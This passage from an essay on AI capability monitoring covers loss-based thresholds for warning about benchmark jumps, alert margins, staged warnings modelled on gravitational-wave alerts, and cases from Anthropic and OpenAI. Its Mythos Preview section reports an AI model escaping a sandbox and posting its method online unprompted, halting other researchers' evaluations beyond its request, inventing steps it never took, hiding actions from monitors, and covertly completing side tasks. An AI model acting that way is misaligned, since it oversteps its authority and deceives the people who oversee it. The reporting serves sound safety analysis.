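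This shows that a pause can be reversible, with a condition for ending it and useful work to do in the meantime. It is much weaker evidence about whether to act on a suspicious score, because the pause was a response to an incident rather than a benchmark result. OpenAI already knew that the agent had reached the internet, so $p$ was close to 1 for the claim that mattered, that its controls had a hole. A monitor who sees a 20-point surprise on a benchmark doesn't have that certainty.

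Even if a pause is reversible, the company can't recover the lost days of training, and its rivals keep working. At METR's 110-day doubling time, the time horizon of the best models grows by about 7% in 11 days. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes OpenAI's prediction that it will have to "hit pause" as other issues emerge, and each pause adds to the lost training time.

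The first pause is closer to the situation of a monitor with an unconfirmed jump. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for it. One was again an incident, the attack on Hugging Face in July. The other was preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI did not wait to find out for certain, and took several steps of very different cost:

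- It paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy.
- It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, while it ran smaller ones to see how the models behaved.
- Once it had determined on 7 August that Astra *may* have critical cyber capabilities, it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and applied its strictest security to Astra's work.

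We can't tell from this how much OpenAI would have done on the capability evidence alone, since the attack also gave it a strong reason to act. OpenAI acknowledges that the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. It accepted this large ongoing expense for a capability it described only as possible.

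The same document contains a rule for acting before confirmation. When the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule sets a maximum $d$ and makes action the default when time runs out. This suits a case where $L$ is very high and the pause affects a single activity that staff can restart. Thirty minutes would be far too short for a public warning about a benchmark score, but the monitor could use the same structure with a limit of a day or a week.

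EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* adds that OpenAI has also held back finished models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The company says that requiring stronger evidence slows releases but gives it more confidence to proceed.

### Alert thresholds and safety margins

A monitor can avoid some of these hurried decisions by setting an alarm below the dangerous level. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, for instance by helping someone carry out a cyberattack. For each one, it also sets a lower "alert threshold", designed to go off if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The gap between the two is the safety buffer.

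When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if necessary, and draws up a response. If the model turns out to be far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the response may include moving the alert threshold.

The benefit is a smaller daily loss $L$, because a model that has passed the alert threshold but not the danger level does little extra harm while the monitor checks it. If $L$ is zero during the check, the upper limit in the invented case rises from 53% to 74%, so even at 66% the monitor can finish the held-out test before warning the public.

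How big should the margin be? It has to cover the time until the next test, the time for the checks and the time to put safeguards in place. If these take $i$, $d$ and $s$ days, and the time horizon doubles every $T$ days, the alert threshold should be at most

$$2^{-(i+d+s)/T}$$

times the danger level. Suppose that the danger level is a time horizon of 40 hours, that the developer tests every 30 days, that the checks take 11 days and that the safeguards take 40. These 81 days are illustrative. With $T = 110$, the alert threshold should be at 60% of the danger level, or 24 hours.

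If progress speeds up and $T$ falls to 55 days, models go from 24 to 40 hours in about 40 days instead of 81. If the next test comes 30 days after a model passes the alert threshold, about ten days remain, which isn't even enough for the checks. To restore the margin, the developer would have to lower the alert threshold to about 14 hours or test much more often. Google allows for running its early warning tests more often or adjusting the alert thresholds if progress suggests that the buffer is no longer adequate.

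A sudden jump is harder to plan for than a faster trend. A model with a 20-hour time horizon is below the alert threshold, but if its successor doubles that figure, the successor is already at the danger level when first tested, and the margin provides no extra time. Testing checkpoints during training helps, because even a large rise between two released models may be gradual between checkpoints. Otherwise the monitor has to use the original calculation, with $L$ at its full value.

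In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities may appear unexpectedly. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best was 34%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who makes the final decision.

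That weakens alert thresholds in practice. A margin of 81 days is useful only if someone starts work when the threshold is reached. Google DeepMind's 2024 *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* said that if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would put further deployment or development on hold, or would use additional measures such as more precise tests. More precise tests may well be the right response, but they are also the easier one for a company that wants to keep going. A commentary on the current version, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the lower capability levels that Google added in April 2026 but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

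A company that can raise its own alert threshold after an alarm could use up the margin a little at a time, with a plausible reason at each step. Publishing each change and the reason for it would help.

### Objections to the calculation

#### Nobody can measure the losses

Nobody knows how much harm a false alarm about an AI model does, let alone how much harm would follow from dismissing a real jump in hacking ability. Karnofsky concedes that estimates of such threats will never be as rigorous as people would like, and that judgement calls will play a large part. Companies have not settled the question either. In the review by Stelling and colleagues, all 12 companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept.

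But the monitor doesn't need exact values. Multiplying $F$, $M$ and $L$ by the same number leaves both limits unchanged, so only their ratios matter, and it is often enough to know whether a ratio is above or below a threshold. With clean transcripts and $p$ at 66%, warning is better than waiting for the held-out test as long as a false alarm is no worse than about 17 days of delay. The loss from dismissing a real jump hardly matters at that point, because warning remains the best choice for any $M$ above about 5. A committee would still have to judge whether a false alarm is worse than 17 days of lost lead time, but it could do that in an afternoon.

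If the committee can't agree on $p$, it can compare the worst cases instead. Warning leads to a loss of at most 10, if the jump is an artefact. Dismissing leads to a loss of at most 30. Checking first has an expected loss of at most 7.5, if the jump is real, so a cautious monitor would check first. If the daily loss doubles, the worst case for checking rises to 12, which is more than the 10 for warning, and the same monitor would warn.

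*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies several rules of this kind to governments preparing for an AI crisis. One rule favours measures that help in many scenarios and don't backfire. Another favours measures that nothing else can replace, and a third is based only on the worst scenarios. In the paper's pilot, most of the rules ranked the options in nearly the same order, with mobilising institutions and joint international action near the top. If that holds up, a government could act without first agreeing on the probabilities or on how much risk to accept. The pilot is thin evidence, though, because it covers 13 of 65 possible government capabilities and at most two people rated each one.

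Mengesha and colleagues also warn that disputes over where a threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, can block action, as they have in climate negotiations. A monitor can reduce this risk if it and the people it will warn agree on the thresholds before any surprising score appears.

*The threshold model revisited* criticises the original medical model for leaving out the decision-maker's values, and shows that it fails when the definition of a disease already includes the bad outcome. The outcome then counts twice, once in the probability and once in the loss. A monitor would make the same mistake by treating a jump as "real" only if it leads to harm. $p$ should be the chance that the model's ability has jumped, and $M$ and $L$ should include the chance that the jump leads to harm.

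#### Extreme losses would justify any warning

If a missed jump could lead to a catastrophe, $M$ might be 3,000 instead of 30. The upper limit then falls to about 3%, and the monitor should warn the public about almost every unusual score. With a large enough $M$, any suspicion would justify a warning.

Part of the answer is that $M$ covers only the loss that the warning would prevent. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 3,000 but the warning has a 1% chance of averting it, $M$ is 30 again. People who argue from extreme losses often don't multiply by this chance.

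The extreme result also depends on what the monitor does after a failed check. When $M$ is 3,000, nearly all the harm from checking comes from the 10% of real jumps that are dismissed because they fail the held-out test. The monitor could instead follow a failed held-out test with an independent replication, and dismiss the jump only if both fail. If the two checks err independently, this dismisses only 1% of real jumps and raises the limit for warning at once from 3% to 14%. But it also lets through about 40% of artefacts, up from 15%.

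False alarms can also do extreme harm. Suppose that each one carries a 10% chance that people will ignore a later warning about a real jump. With $M$ at 3,000, this adds 300 to the harm of a false alarm, and the limit returns to 46%. Raising $M$ further barely changes the limit, because both sides of the comparison grow with $M$.

These replies don't fully answer the objection, because the 1% and the 10% are guesses, and someone with different guesses could still warn at a 3% chance of a real jump. But the replies do show that a huge potential loss doesn't automatically favour the most public action. At 3%, telling a few experts and asking for better tests is easy to defend with either set of guesses.

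Acting on a mere possibility is hard to avoid when a model has passed the hardest practical test. Karnofsky calls such tests "limit evals" and proposes, for example, having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a biological weapon. A model that passes may still lack the dangerous ability, but nobody has a practical way left to find out. He says developers should then arguably assume a strong possibility that the model has the ability, and act on it. With no check left, the monitor has to choose between warning and dismissing, so the limit in the calculation is $F/(F+M)$.

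#### Repeated false alarms make the next one worse

A monitor who warns at 66% will be wrong about one time in three. After a few false alarms, journalists and officials may stop listening, so $F$ shouldn't stay at 10. Suppose each public false alarm raises $F$ by half. The probability needed to justify a public warning then rises from 53% to 63% after one false alarm, 72% after two and 79% after three. Clean transcripts alone would still justify a warning after the first false alarm, but not after the second.

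This is a good reason to count false alarms and raise the limit as they accumulate, but not to wait for certainty from the beginning. Silence about a jump that turns out to be real also damages a monitor's reputation, and the formula omits that damage unless the monitor adds it to $M$. Wording also matters to $F$, which should grow more slowly if the monitor states odds instead of announcing each jump as a fact, because a monitor who gives a two-in-three chance and is wrong a third of the time has judged the odds correctly.

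This problem is smaller for the less public actions. Even if two false alarms increased the downside of every action by the same proportion, the limits for telling experts and for a month's hold would be about 39% and 60%. Since 66% is above both, the monitor should still take both actions immediately, but wait for the held-out test before telling the public.

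## How to issue a warning that may be withdrawn

A monitor that issues a warning before finishing its checks will sometimes have to withdraw it. It can plan for this with a staged warning, which begins as a provisional notice to a few recipients, is updated as each check finishes, and ends in confirmation or withdrawal.

The earlier calculation treated a warning as final. Suppose instead that the monitor labels the warning provisional, runs the five-day held-out test, and withdraws the warning if the model fails. Suppose also that a false alarm does 4 days' worth of harm if the monitor withdraws it that quickly, and 10 days' worth otherwise. The other numbers stay the same, with a 50% chance that the jump is real.

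| Choice (illustrative) | Loss if the jump is real | Loss if it is an artefact | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check first | 7.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Warn and never withdraw | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Warn provisionally | 3 | 4.9 | 3.95 |

The 3 comes from the one in ten real jumps that fail the test, causing the monitor to withdraw a correct warning. Issuing a provisional warning is better than checking first when the chance of a real jump is above 43%, compared with 53% for a final warning. This assumes that recipients act on a provisional warning as they would on a confirmed one. If they wait for the test instead, issuing a provisional warning is no better than checking first.

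### Alerts from the gravitational-wave observatories

Astronomers already issue alerts that may be withdrawn. LIGO in the United States, Virgo in Italy and KAGRA in Japan detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in space from collisions between black holes or neutron stars. Some collisions also give off light, which telescopes have to find before it fades. *Rapid data quality investigations of gravitational-wave events* (Davis, Yarbrough and colleagues, 2026) reports that the glow from a 2017 collision peaked after one to two days. Ruling out a disturbance in the detectors also takes time, so the observatories send the alert first and check it afterwards.

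The timings below come mostly from their fourth observing run, O4, which lasted from May 2023 to November 2025.

| Notice | Sender | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Software | Up to a minute before the collision |
| First preliminary | Software | Median of 30 seconds after it |
| Second preliminary | Software | Within about five minutes |
| Initial (confirmation) or retraction | People | Usually within tens of minutes, at most 24 hours |
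| Update | People | Whenever the analysis improves |

The 30-second figure is from *Low-latency gravitational wave alert infrastructure and new data products for multi-messenger astronomy* (Sharma Chaudhary, Toivonen and colleagues, 2026). *The LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA Observing Run 4* (Arnaud, Driggers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the human decision has also become faster and more predictable.

Each notice gives an estimated false-alarm rate, which is how often noise alone would produce a candidate at least that strong. According to LIGO/Virgo/KAGRA's *Data Analysis*, an alert about a collision is "significant" if noise is expected to produce such a candidate in a single search program no more than once in six months. Several programs run at once, so the observatories multiply that rate by a cautious factor of six and expect about one false alarm a month, plus about one a year from searches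 for other kinds of signal. Weaker candidates also get an automatic notice, but nobody vets them. There had been 5,057 of those by 8 November 2025.

People retract about one significant alert in ten.

| Period | Significant alerts | Retracted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| O3 (2019–20) | 80 | 24 | 30% |
| O4, first part | 93 | 11 | 12% |
| O4, second part | 114 | 9 | 8% |
| All of O4 to 8 November 2025 | 280 | 29 | 10% |

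The O3 figures are from *Virgo Detector Characterization and Data Quality* (2022). The figures for the two parts of O4 are from *GWTC-4.0* (2025) and *GWTC-5.0* (2026), and the total is from LIGO/Virgo/KAGRA's public alert list.

The number of retractions is close to what the stated false-alarm rate predicts. O4 had about 24 months of observing up to 8 November 2025, excluding the long breaks, so noise should have produced about 26 significant false alarms. The observatories retracted 29. The agreement is partly luck, because at least seven of the 29 came from early-warning searches, which have their own threshold, and some false alarms were probably never retracted. But if the stated rate had been wrong by a factor of five, the two numbers would have been clearly different.

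The retractions seem to have been correct. None of the 11 alerts retracted in the first part of O4 reappeared in later, more careful analysis, though five alerts that had not been retracted looked weaker in that analysis. Apart from the early warnings, every candidate retracted in that period had been rated significant by only one search program.

A retraction does not mean that the original notice was wrong. The public list gives an alert of 3 October 2025 a 72% chance of being a neutron-star collision and a 28% chance of coming from something on Earth. The alert was later retracted. If the probabilities are accurate, more than a quarter of such alerts should be retracted.

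#### How people decide

Two people are on duty around the clock. Shifts rotate among three regions (Europe and Africa, Asia and the Pacific, and the Americas) so that everyone works in daylight. The people on duty can call on specialists for each part of the system, and a larger group meets at short notice for hard cases. Arnaud and colleagues report that by July 2025 more than 600 people had worked over 4,000 shifts and vetted more than 200 alerts, or nearly 20 shifts for each alert.

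Davis and colleagues sort the checks by how soon the results are needed. Results that arrive within five minutes can inform most retractions. Many survey telescopes start to observe after about an hour, and after a day the light may already be fading. Software now finds 96% of the data problems that people found during O3, but it has a 24% false-alarm rate, which is one reason to keep people involved. The observatories require strong evidence before they call a candidate false, because they don't want to discard a real signal.

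The notices show their status clearly. LIGO/Virgo/KAGRA's *Change Log* (2025) records that the observatories dropped a field for whether people had vetted an event. The field was redundant because preliminary notices are by definition unvetted and initial notices are vetted. The observatories also made retractions a separate notice type instead of a field within a notice, and made later notices cite the ones they replace.

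During O3, one withdrawal took about 80 minutes, partly because of a fault in the connection to the network that distributes alerts. Anyone who copies this system should test the withdrawal channel as carefully as the warning channel.

### What carries over to AI

An AI monitor can copy most of the procedure, including the separate notice types, the named person on duty and the deadlines tied to what recipients have to decide. It doesn't need two people awake at all hours. In the invented case, an apparent jump comes up about once a month, and a day's delay is tolerable.

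An AI monitor can't calculate a false-alarm rate the way gravitational-wave observatories do, because it has no large supply of benchmark scores from models known not to have jumped. Gravitational-wave detectors record noise almost all the time, so their search programs can estimate how often noise looks like a signal. The figure of 0.7 flukes a month calculated for the invented case counts only false alarms caused by chance. Even the observatories have to assume that past noise resembles present noise, and Davis and colleagues name failures of this assumption as one of the two sources of false alerts. The equivalent failure for an AI monitor is an out-of-date trend line.

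An AI monitor also won't soon have a record to test its probabilities against. Suppose it gives each warning a two-in-three chance of being right, but only half prove right. It would need nearly 60 warnings to have an 80% chance of detecting the error. At ten warnings a year, that would take almost six years, and the models, benchmarks and typical artefacts would all have changed by then.

Drills could fill part of the gap. Sharma Chaudhary and colleagues describe a test in which the observatories added 2,364 simulated collisions to a week of recorded data and ran it through the whole alert system. An AI monitor could do something similar by giving its staff a mix of sound results and results with a planted fault, such as a leaked task set or a swapped checkpoint. That would replace the guessed pass rates in the earlier tables with measured ones, at least for faults that someone has thought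 of, but it would not show how often such faults occur.

The other big difference is that colliding stars don't react to the announcement, whereas rival companies and attackers do.

### A provisional warning for the invented case

Suppose an outside evaluator sees the score of 30 out of 50 on the morning of Monday 11 January and immediately tells the developer and the national AI institute. By evening it has read the transcripts and found nothing wrong, and it publishes the second version below. Every detail is illustrative.

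| Part | Text of the warning |
|---|---|
| Status | PROVISIONAL. Version 2, 11 January, 18:00 UTC. Replaces version 1, which we sent to two organisations this morning. We may withdraw this warning. |
| Result | The new model solved 30 of 50 tasks on an agent benchmark. The earlier trend predicted 20. |
| Checks done | We confirmed which checkpoint produced the score, repeated the run, regraded the successes by hand and read the transcripts. We found no serious fault. |
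| Checks pending | 50 held-out tasks, due 18 January. Replication by a second team with its own harness and grader, due 25 January. |
| Chance that the jump is real | About 2 in 3 if half of past scores like this were real. About 1 in 6 if only a tenth were. We think the first is closer, but nobody has measured it. |
| What would make us withdraw | Fewer than 26 successes on the held-out tasks, unless we find a fault in the test within two days. |
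| Next update | 18 January, 18:00 UTC, whether or not the results are in. |
| Action asked for | Developer: postpone the release until the next update. Government evaluators: get harder tests ready. Everyone else: nothing irreversible yet. |
| Interests | The developer gave us free access to the model. It did not see this text before publication. |

The "2 in 3" is based only on the clean transcripts, so it is probably a little low. The second figure matters because a reader who believes the lower base rate has good reason to wait a week.

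The evaluator should also decide now how to respond to each later result. A pass on the held-out tasks would raise the chance that the jump is real to 92%, and the evaluator would confirm the jump. If the replication then failed, the chance would drop to 62%, and the evaluator would issue an update making the warning provisional again. A failure on the held-out tasks with no fault in the test would lower the chance to 18%, and the evaluator would withdraw the warning.

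Because 18% is still not zero, the withdrawal should give the new figure and say which check failed, so that a government institute with harder tests can run them anyway. The evaluator should send the withdrawal to everyone who received the warning. It should also keep the original warning online, marked as withdrawn, because deleting it would prevent others from checking the evaluator's record.

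### Who should hear first

The first version of the warning should go to people who can check the result or limit the damage without a public announcement, such as the developer and a government institute. Telling both at once also stops a developer from keeping bad news to itself. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), which drew on a two-day workshop, proposes a similar duty for cases where the developer finds the jump. Companies would quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a system modelled on bank supervision, in which an independent working group would receive early signs that a model is escaping control.

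A government can only use a warning if someone there has to respond. Mengesha and colleagues argue that states should settle who will act, and with what authority, well before a model crosses a threshold. Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), an opinion piece by the head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, suggests a weekly council of AI companies and security officials. The council would send its assessment to a single White House official with the power to order more tests. One accountable recipient is a good idea, but a weekly meeting is slow. A warning that arrives at a random moment would wait an average of three and a half days for the next meeting, which is most of the five days that the provisional warning was supposed to save. Urgent warnings would need to go directly to the official.

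If the jump is in hacking ability, the makers of the software at risk should hear about it next. Attackers also read public warnings, and may try to obtain the model or use known flaws before anyone fixes them. The public version can give the kind of ability that has improved and the strength of the evidence, with the methods kept in a confidential annex.

Every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. A leaked score usually spreads without the list of pending checks, so a rival may mistake an artefact for a real jump. *Information Hazards in AI Races* cites earlier work in which an actor that overestimates its rival invests too much in capability and too little in safety, which raises the risk for everyone. The monitor can keep the confidential stage short, a day in the example, and prepare the public version in advance. If the score leaks, the monitor can publish the odds and the pending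 checks within the hour.

A developer may exaggerate a jump to impress investors or hide one to avoid regulation. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a member of the New York Assembly on tech companies' long history of "messaging one thing and then paying their lobbyists" to do the opposite. Even a sincere warning can look like advertising, as when OpenAI's chief executive called Anthropic's presentation of Claude Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing".

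### When rivals doubt a warning

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* examines the effects of such suspicion. In the model, two competing laboratories each have a private early-warning system, and each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its warning evidence to the other. If a laboratory stops to work on safety, it may lose its place in the race and its rival gains ground. Each laboratory therefore has reason to suspect that the other's evidence exaggerates the risk.

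The paper's first result is a "hysteresis trap", in which both laboratories set their risk threshold for acting too high because they fear falling behind, so even compelling warnings don't lead to joint action. The second result is that a laboratory that shares only its most alarming evidence can make its rival trust all shared evidence less. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence for itself.

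A small calculation shows how much verification could matter. Suppose a laboratory that has found a real jump would warn its rival 90% of the time, and one that has not would do so 60% of the time, to slow the rival down. The warning then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, and a rival that started at 50% moves to 60%. Now let an outside evaluator run the held-out test, which a real jump passes 90% of the time and an artefact 15%, and let the rival hear of the warning only if the model passes. The ratio becomes

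$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.15} = 9,$$

and the rival moves to 90%. These numbers are illustrative, and they assume that an invented jump is no better at passing the test than any other artefact. The evaluator has to choose the tasks itself, or the laboratory could pick ones on which its model does well.

Verification doesn't remove the fear of falling behind, though. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a larger kind of warning, a limited AI disaster. In its model of a winner-takes-all race, such a disaster changes little unless it leads to rules that alter what competitors stand to gain or lose. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, also quotes a paper in which a firm that can detect its rival's actions faster loses less by waiting for the rival to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, more transparency can therefore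 make an early stop less likely at first, and it helps only once detection is very fast.

#### When rivals believe it too well

A rival may also respond badly to a warning it fully believes. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory with verified evidence of a hazard that nobody doubts. Such findings are more common in advanced laboratories, so the warning is also some evidence that the sender is ahead. The rival then decides whether to speed up.

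A laboratory gets a benefit $b$ from warning, because defenders can act and because it may receive a reward. It pays a cost $k$ to prepare the report. If the rival speeds up with probability $x$, the laboratory also expects to lose $Kx$, where $K$ is larger if the laboratory has a lead to lose. So it warns only if

$$k \le b - Kx.$$

In Ding's numerical example, $b$ is 4, $K$ is 3 for an advanced laboratory and 1 for any other, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. An advanced laboratory then warns only if the cost is no more than 2.2, while the limit for other laboratories is 3.4. At a cost of 3, an advanced laboratory stays silent about a hazard that a less advanced one would report. Overall, 18% of advanced laboratories with evidence of a hazard warn, compared with 28% of other laboratories with such evidence.

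Paying laboratories to warn brings in more reports but also makes the rival speed up more often, and beyond some point a larger reward increases the risk of an accident. A confidential channel to defenders works much better. In the same example, adding one cuts the share of public warnings that make the rival speed up from 61% to 8%, and warnings then reduce accident risk by more than six times as much. These figures depend on chosen inputs and are not estimates for real companies. The model also assumes that a warning reveals nothing directly about the sender's progress, but a notice that gives a benchmark score reveals some of it.

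Whether to let the rival verify the evidence, as one model implies, or keep it from the rival, as the other implies, depends on who has to act. If software makers can remove the danger by fixing flaws, the rival needn't know until they have finished. If both laboratories have to slow down, the rival must be convinced, and outside verification is worth the risk that the rival speeds up instead.

### Whether false alarms reduce later response

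The earlier calculation assumed that each public false alarm makes the next one 50% more harmful, because people stop listening. Research on weather warnings supports the general idea but not a specific number. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that earlier false alarms had little influence on whether people evacuated.

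The difference may be partly due to how much people know about the threat from other sources. Television covers a hurricane for days, while a tornado warning may be a household's only information. Most recipients of an AI warning are like that household, because they can't test the model themselves.

Stating a probability in the warning seems to help. In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants decided whether to treat roads against ice, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms did not significantly change how often they followed the advice, but adding the probability of freezing made them follow it more often and decide better. Participants in an experiment lose only points, so the effect on a minister or a chief executive could be weaker.

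The gravitational-wave alerts show that an expert audience can tolerate many withdrawals. The observatories retracted 30% of their public alerts in O3, but IceCube, a neutrino detector at the South Pole, kept responding in O4. According to *Results from IceCube Searches for High-energy Neutrinos Coincident with Gravitational-Wave Alerts* (2025), it now searches its data automatically after every alert and update, and its median response time has fallen from 56 minutes to 22. But an automatic search takes IceCube little effort and runs however many earlier alerts were withdrawn. A company that postpones a release over a false alarm loses money, and its managers will remember that when the next warning comes.

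This is a reason to ask for responses that take little effort at the provisional stage, ideally ones that recipients have agreed to in advance. A government institute could promise to run its harder tests after any provisional warning above an agreed probability, just as IceCube searches after every alert. Its response would then not depend on how annoyed people were by the last false alarm.

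## Cases in which someone acted before the evidence was complete

Since May 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government have all acted on unconfirmed suspicions about AI models. Their responses ranged from switching on extra filters to cutting off every user of two commercial models, most of those users for 19 days.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic's policy at the time required a package of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for any model that could significantly help people with a basic science education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy also required these safeguards if Anthropic had not yet determined that a model was far enough below that capability threshold.

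Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tasks that stand in for weapons work. Some outside red-teamers also found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Before the launch, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, had experts probe it, and tested it on virology and on evading the screening of DNA orders. The results did not show that the model was above the threshold, but they could not rule it out. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that went through the same evaluations, improved only modestly and stayed clear of the threshold.

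Anthropic launched Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections while it was still evaluating whether the model needed them. The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, AI models that read requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous content. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. One of them limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems, which would slow a theft because the weights are very large files.

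This caused little disruption mainly because Anthropic had started early. Sonnet 3.7 was below the threshold in February 2025 but had improved enough to suggest that a later model might reach it. After that launch, the company decided to build the ASL-3 safeguards for its next top model whether or not they turned out to be necessary. It paid outsiders to attack the new classifiers while they were protecting Sonnet 3.7, and fixed what they found. When the results for Opus 4 were unclear, Anthropic only had to turn on safeguards it had already built. If it had started building them then, it would have had to choose between delaying the release and launching with weaker protection.

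The safeguards used a moderate amount of extra computing and blocked some requests from legitimate users. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described the overall cost to the company as reasonable. Anthropic could also remove the safeguards if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Under the earlier loss comparison, such a small and reversible burden justifies acting even when the probability that the model has reached the threshold is low.

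Anthropic doesn't seem to have settled whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Nine months after the launch, it wrote that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But passing those tests was not a strong case that the risk was high. The company had supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. In April 2026, Anthropic still found it "hard to be confident" about whether a model had crossed the equivalent threshold. Attention had moved to newer models by then, and a verdict on Opus 4 would have changed little.

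Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and other developers to act, but found that its uncertainty about whether its model had reached one made its case weak. It could still protect its own model without settling the question, because that required nobody else's agreement.

### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

Two months later, OpenAI took a similar step without a striking test result. ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July 2025, can browse the web and run code for its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports mixed results on biology.

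| Test | ChatGPT agent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 350 questions on virology experiments that went wrong | No better than earlier models | All models beat the human average of 40% |
| 108 questions on faulty laboratory protocols | Best of the models tested | Below the median expert's 42% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | Above 63%, a score that only one in five PhD experts beats | Below the experts' consensus score of 80% |
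| 10 very hard questions that need a literature search | 4 correct | OpenAI's o3 averaged 1.5 |

The last result is the most suggestive, but it comes from only ten questions. A model that answered each correctly 15% of the time would get at least four right about one time in 20. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that ran this test, had also chosen questions that o3 usually gets wrong, which tends to make any other model look better by comparison. On some of SecureBio's other tests, the agent switched partway through from searching to answering after a single short step, and it scored below o3.

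Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse requests. They rated it about 7.7 out of 10 on average for the tasks they tried, and thought it could cut days of research to minutes. It also made mistakes that could set a fairly experienced person back by months.

OpenAI treated the model as "High" risk in biology without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is how OpenAI defines that level. OpenAI's earlier models were already close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together bring a model to it.

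A monitor that looks only for jumps would miss this kind of gradual progress. Suppose five successive models each gain 4 points on a 50-task benchmark where each score has a standard error of 7 points. No model stands out from the one before it, yet the last scores 20 points above the starting point. Comparing each model with a fixed reference, as well as with its predecessor and the trend, would reveal the accumulated gain.

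In Fortune (2025), the OpenAI safety researcher Keren Gu confirmed that the company had activated safeguards without definitive evidence. These included training the model to refuse suspicious biology requests and flagging others for expert review. OpenAI did not quantify their cost.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 three weeks later, it again chose the High level and said it still lacked definitive evidence. In 2026, it extended the same treatment to its Instant line for the first time, with GPT-5.5 Instant. Such a precaution may well become permanent even though the company can in principle reverse it, because each new model is at least as capable as the last and nobody has proved the old one safe.

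### Claude Mythos Preview, February to June 2026

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Anthropic acted twice, first to protect its own systems and then to limit who could use the model for hacking. Outsiders tested the second decision within days and were still arguing about it two months later.

#### One day of checks before internal use

During training, the model looked likely to be very capable. Anthropic had previously let staff use a new model, including in coding tools that act with little supervision, as soon as it judged a checkpoint ready. This time, it first kept the model out of those tools for 24 hours and gave access only to a small group of testers.

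The purpose was to find out whether the model might damage the company's systems, not to confirm the jump. A team ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel:

- It replayed a week of real requests from staff to coding agents and monitored what the new model did with them.
- Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.
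- Other tests looked for deliberate underperformance, for skill at evading safeguards, and for behaviour that changed when the testers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested.

The team found no sign of coherent harmful goals, though the model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. It also sometimes invented steps it had not carried out. Research leaders approved wider internal use, which began on 24 February.

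The review missed the worst behaviour. Over the following weeks, early versions of the model caused a few dozen significant incidents inside the company. In one test, a simulated user asked the model to break out of a restricted computer and message a researcher. It did, then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. In another incident, a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, and it stopped everyone else's similar evaluations.

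Anthropic's explanation is that the review did not put the model through enough long working sessions, which is where these problems arose. Automated testers struggle to fake such sessions convincingly, the small group of users could not produce much variety, and the deadline drew attention to blatant failures. Some of the behaviour was also too rare to catch in a day. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool. At a rate of exactly one in a million, a team would need about 3 million transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing even one:

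$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{10^{-6}} \approx 3{,}000{,}000.$$

Passing the review was therefore only weak evidence against rare or slow-building problems, and the monitoring that continued afterwards was the more useful check. Anthropic still thinks the review was worth the day it took and plans to repeat it, with a rehearsal on an earlier checkpoint. That seems right for a one-day review, as long as nobody treats a pass as proof that there are no problems.

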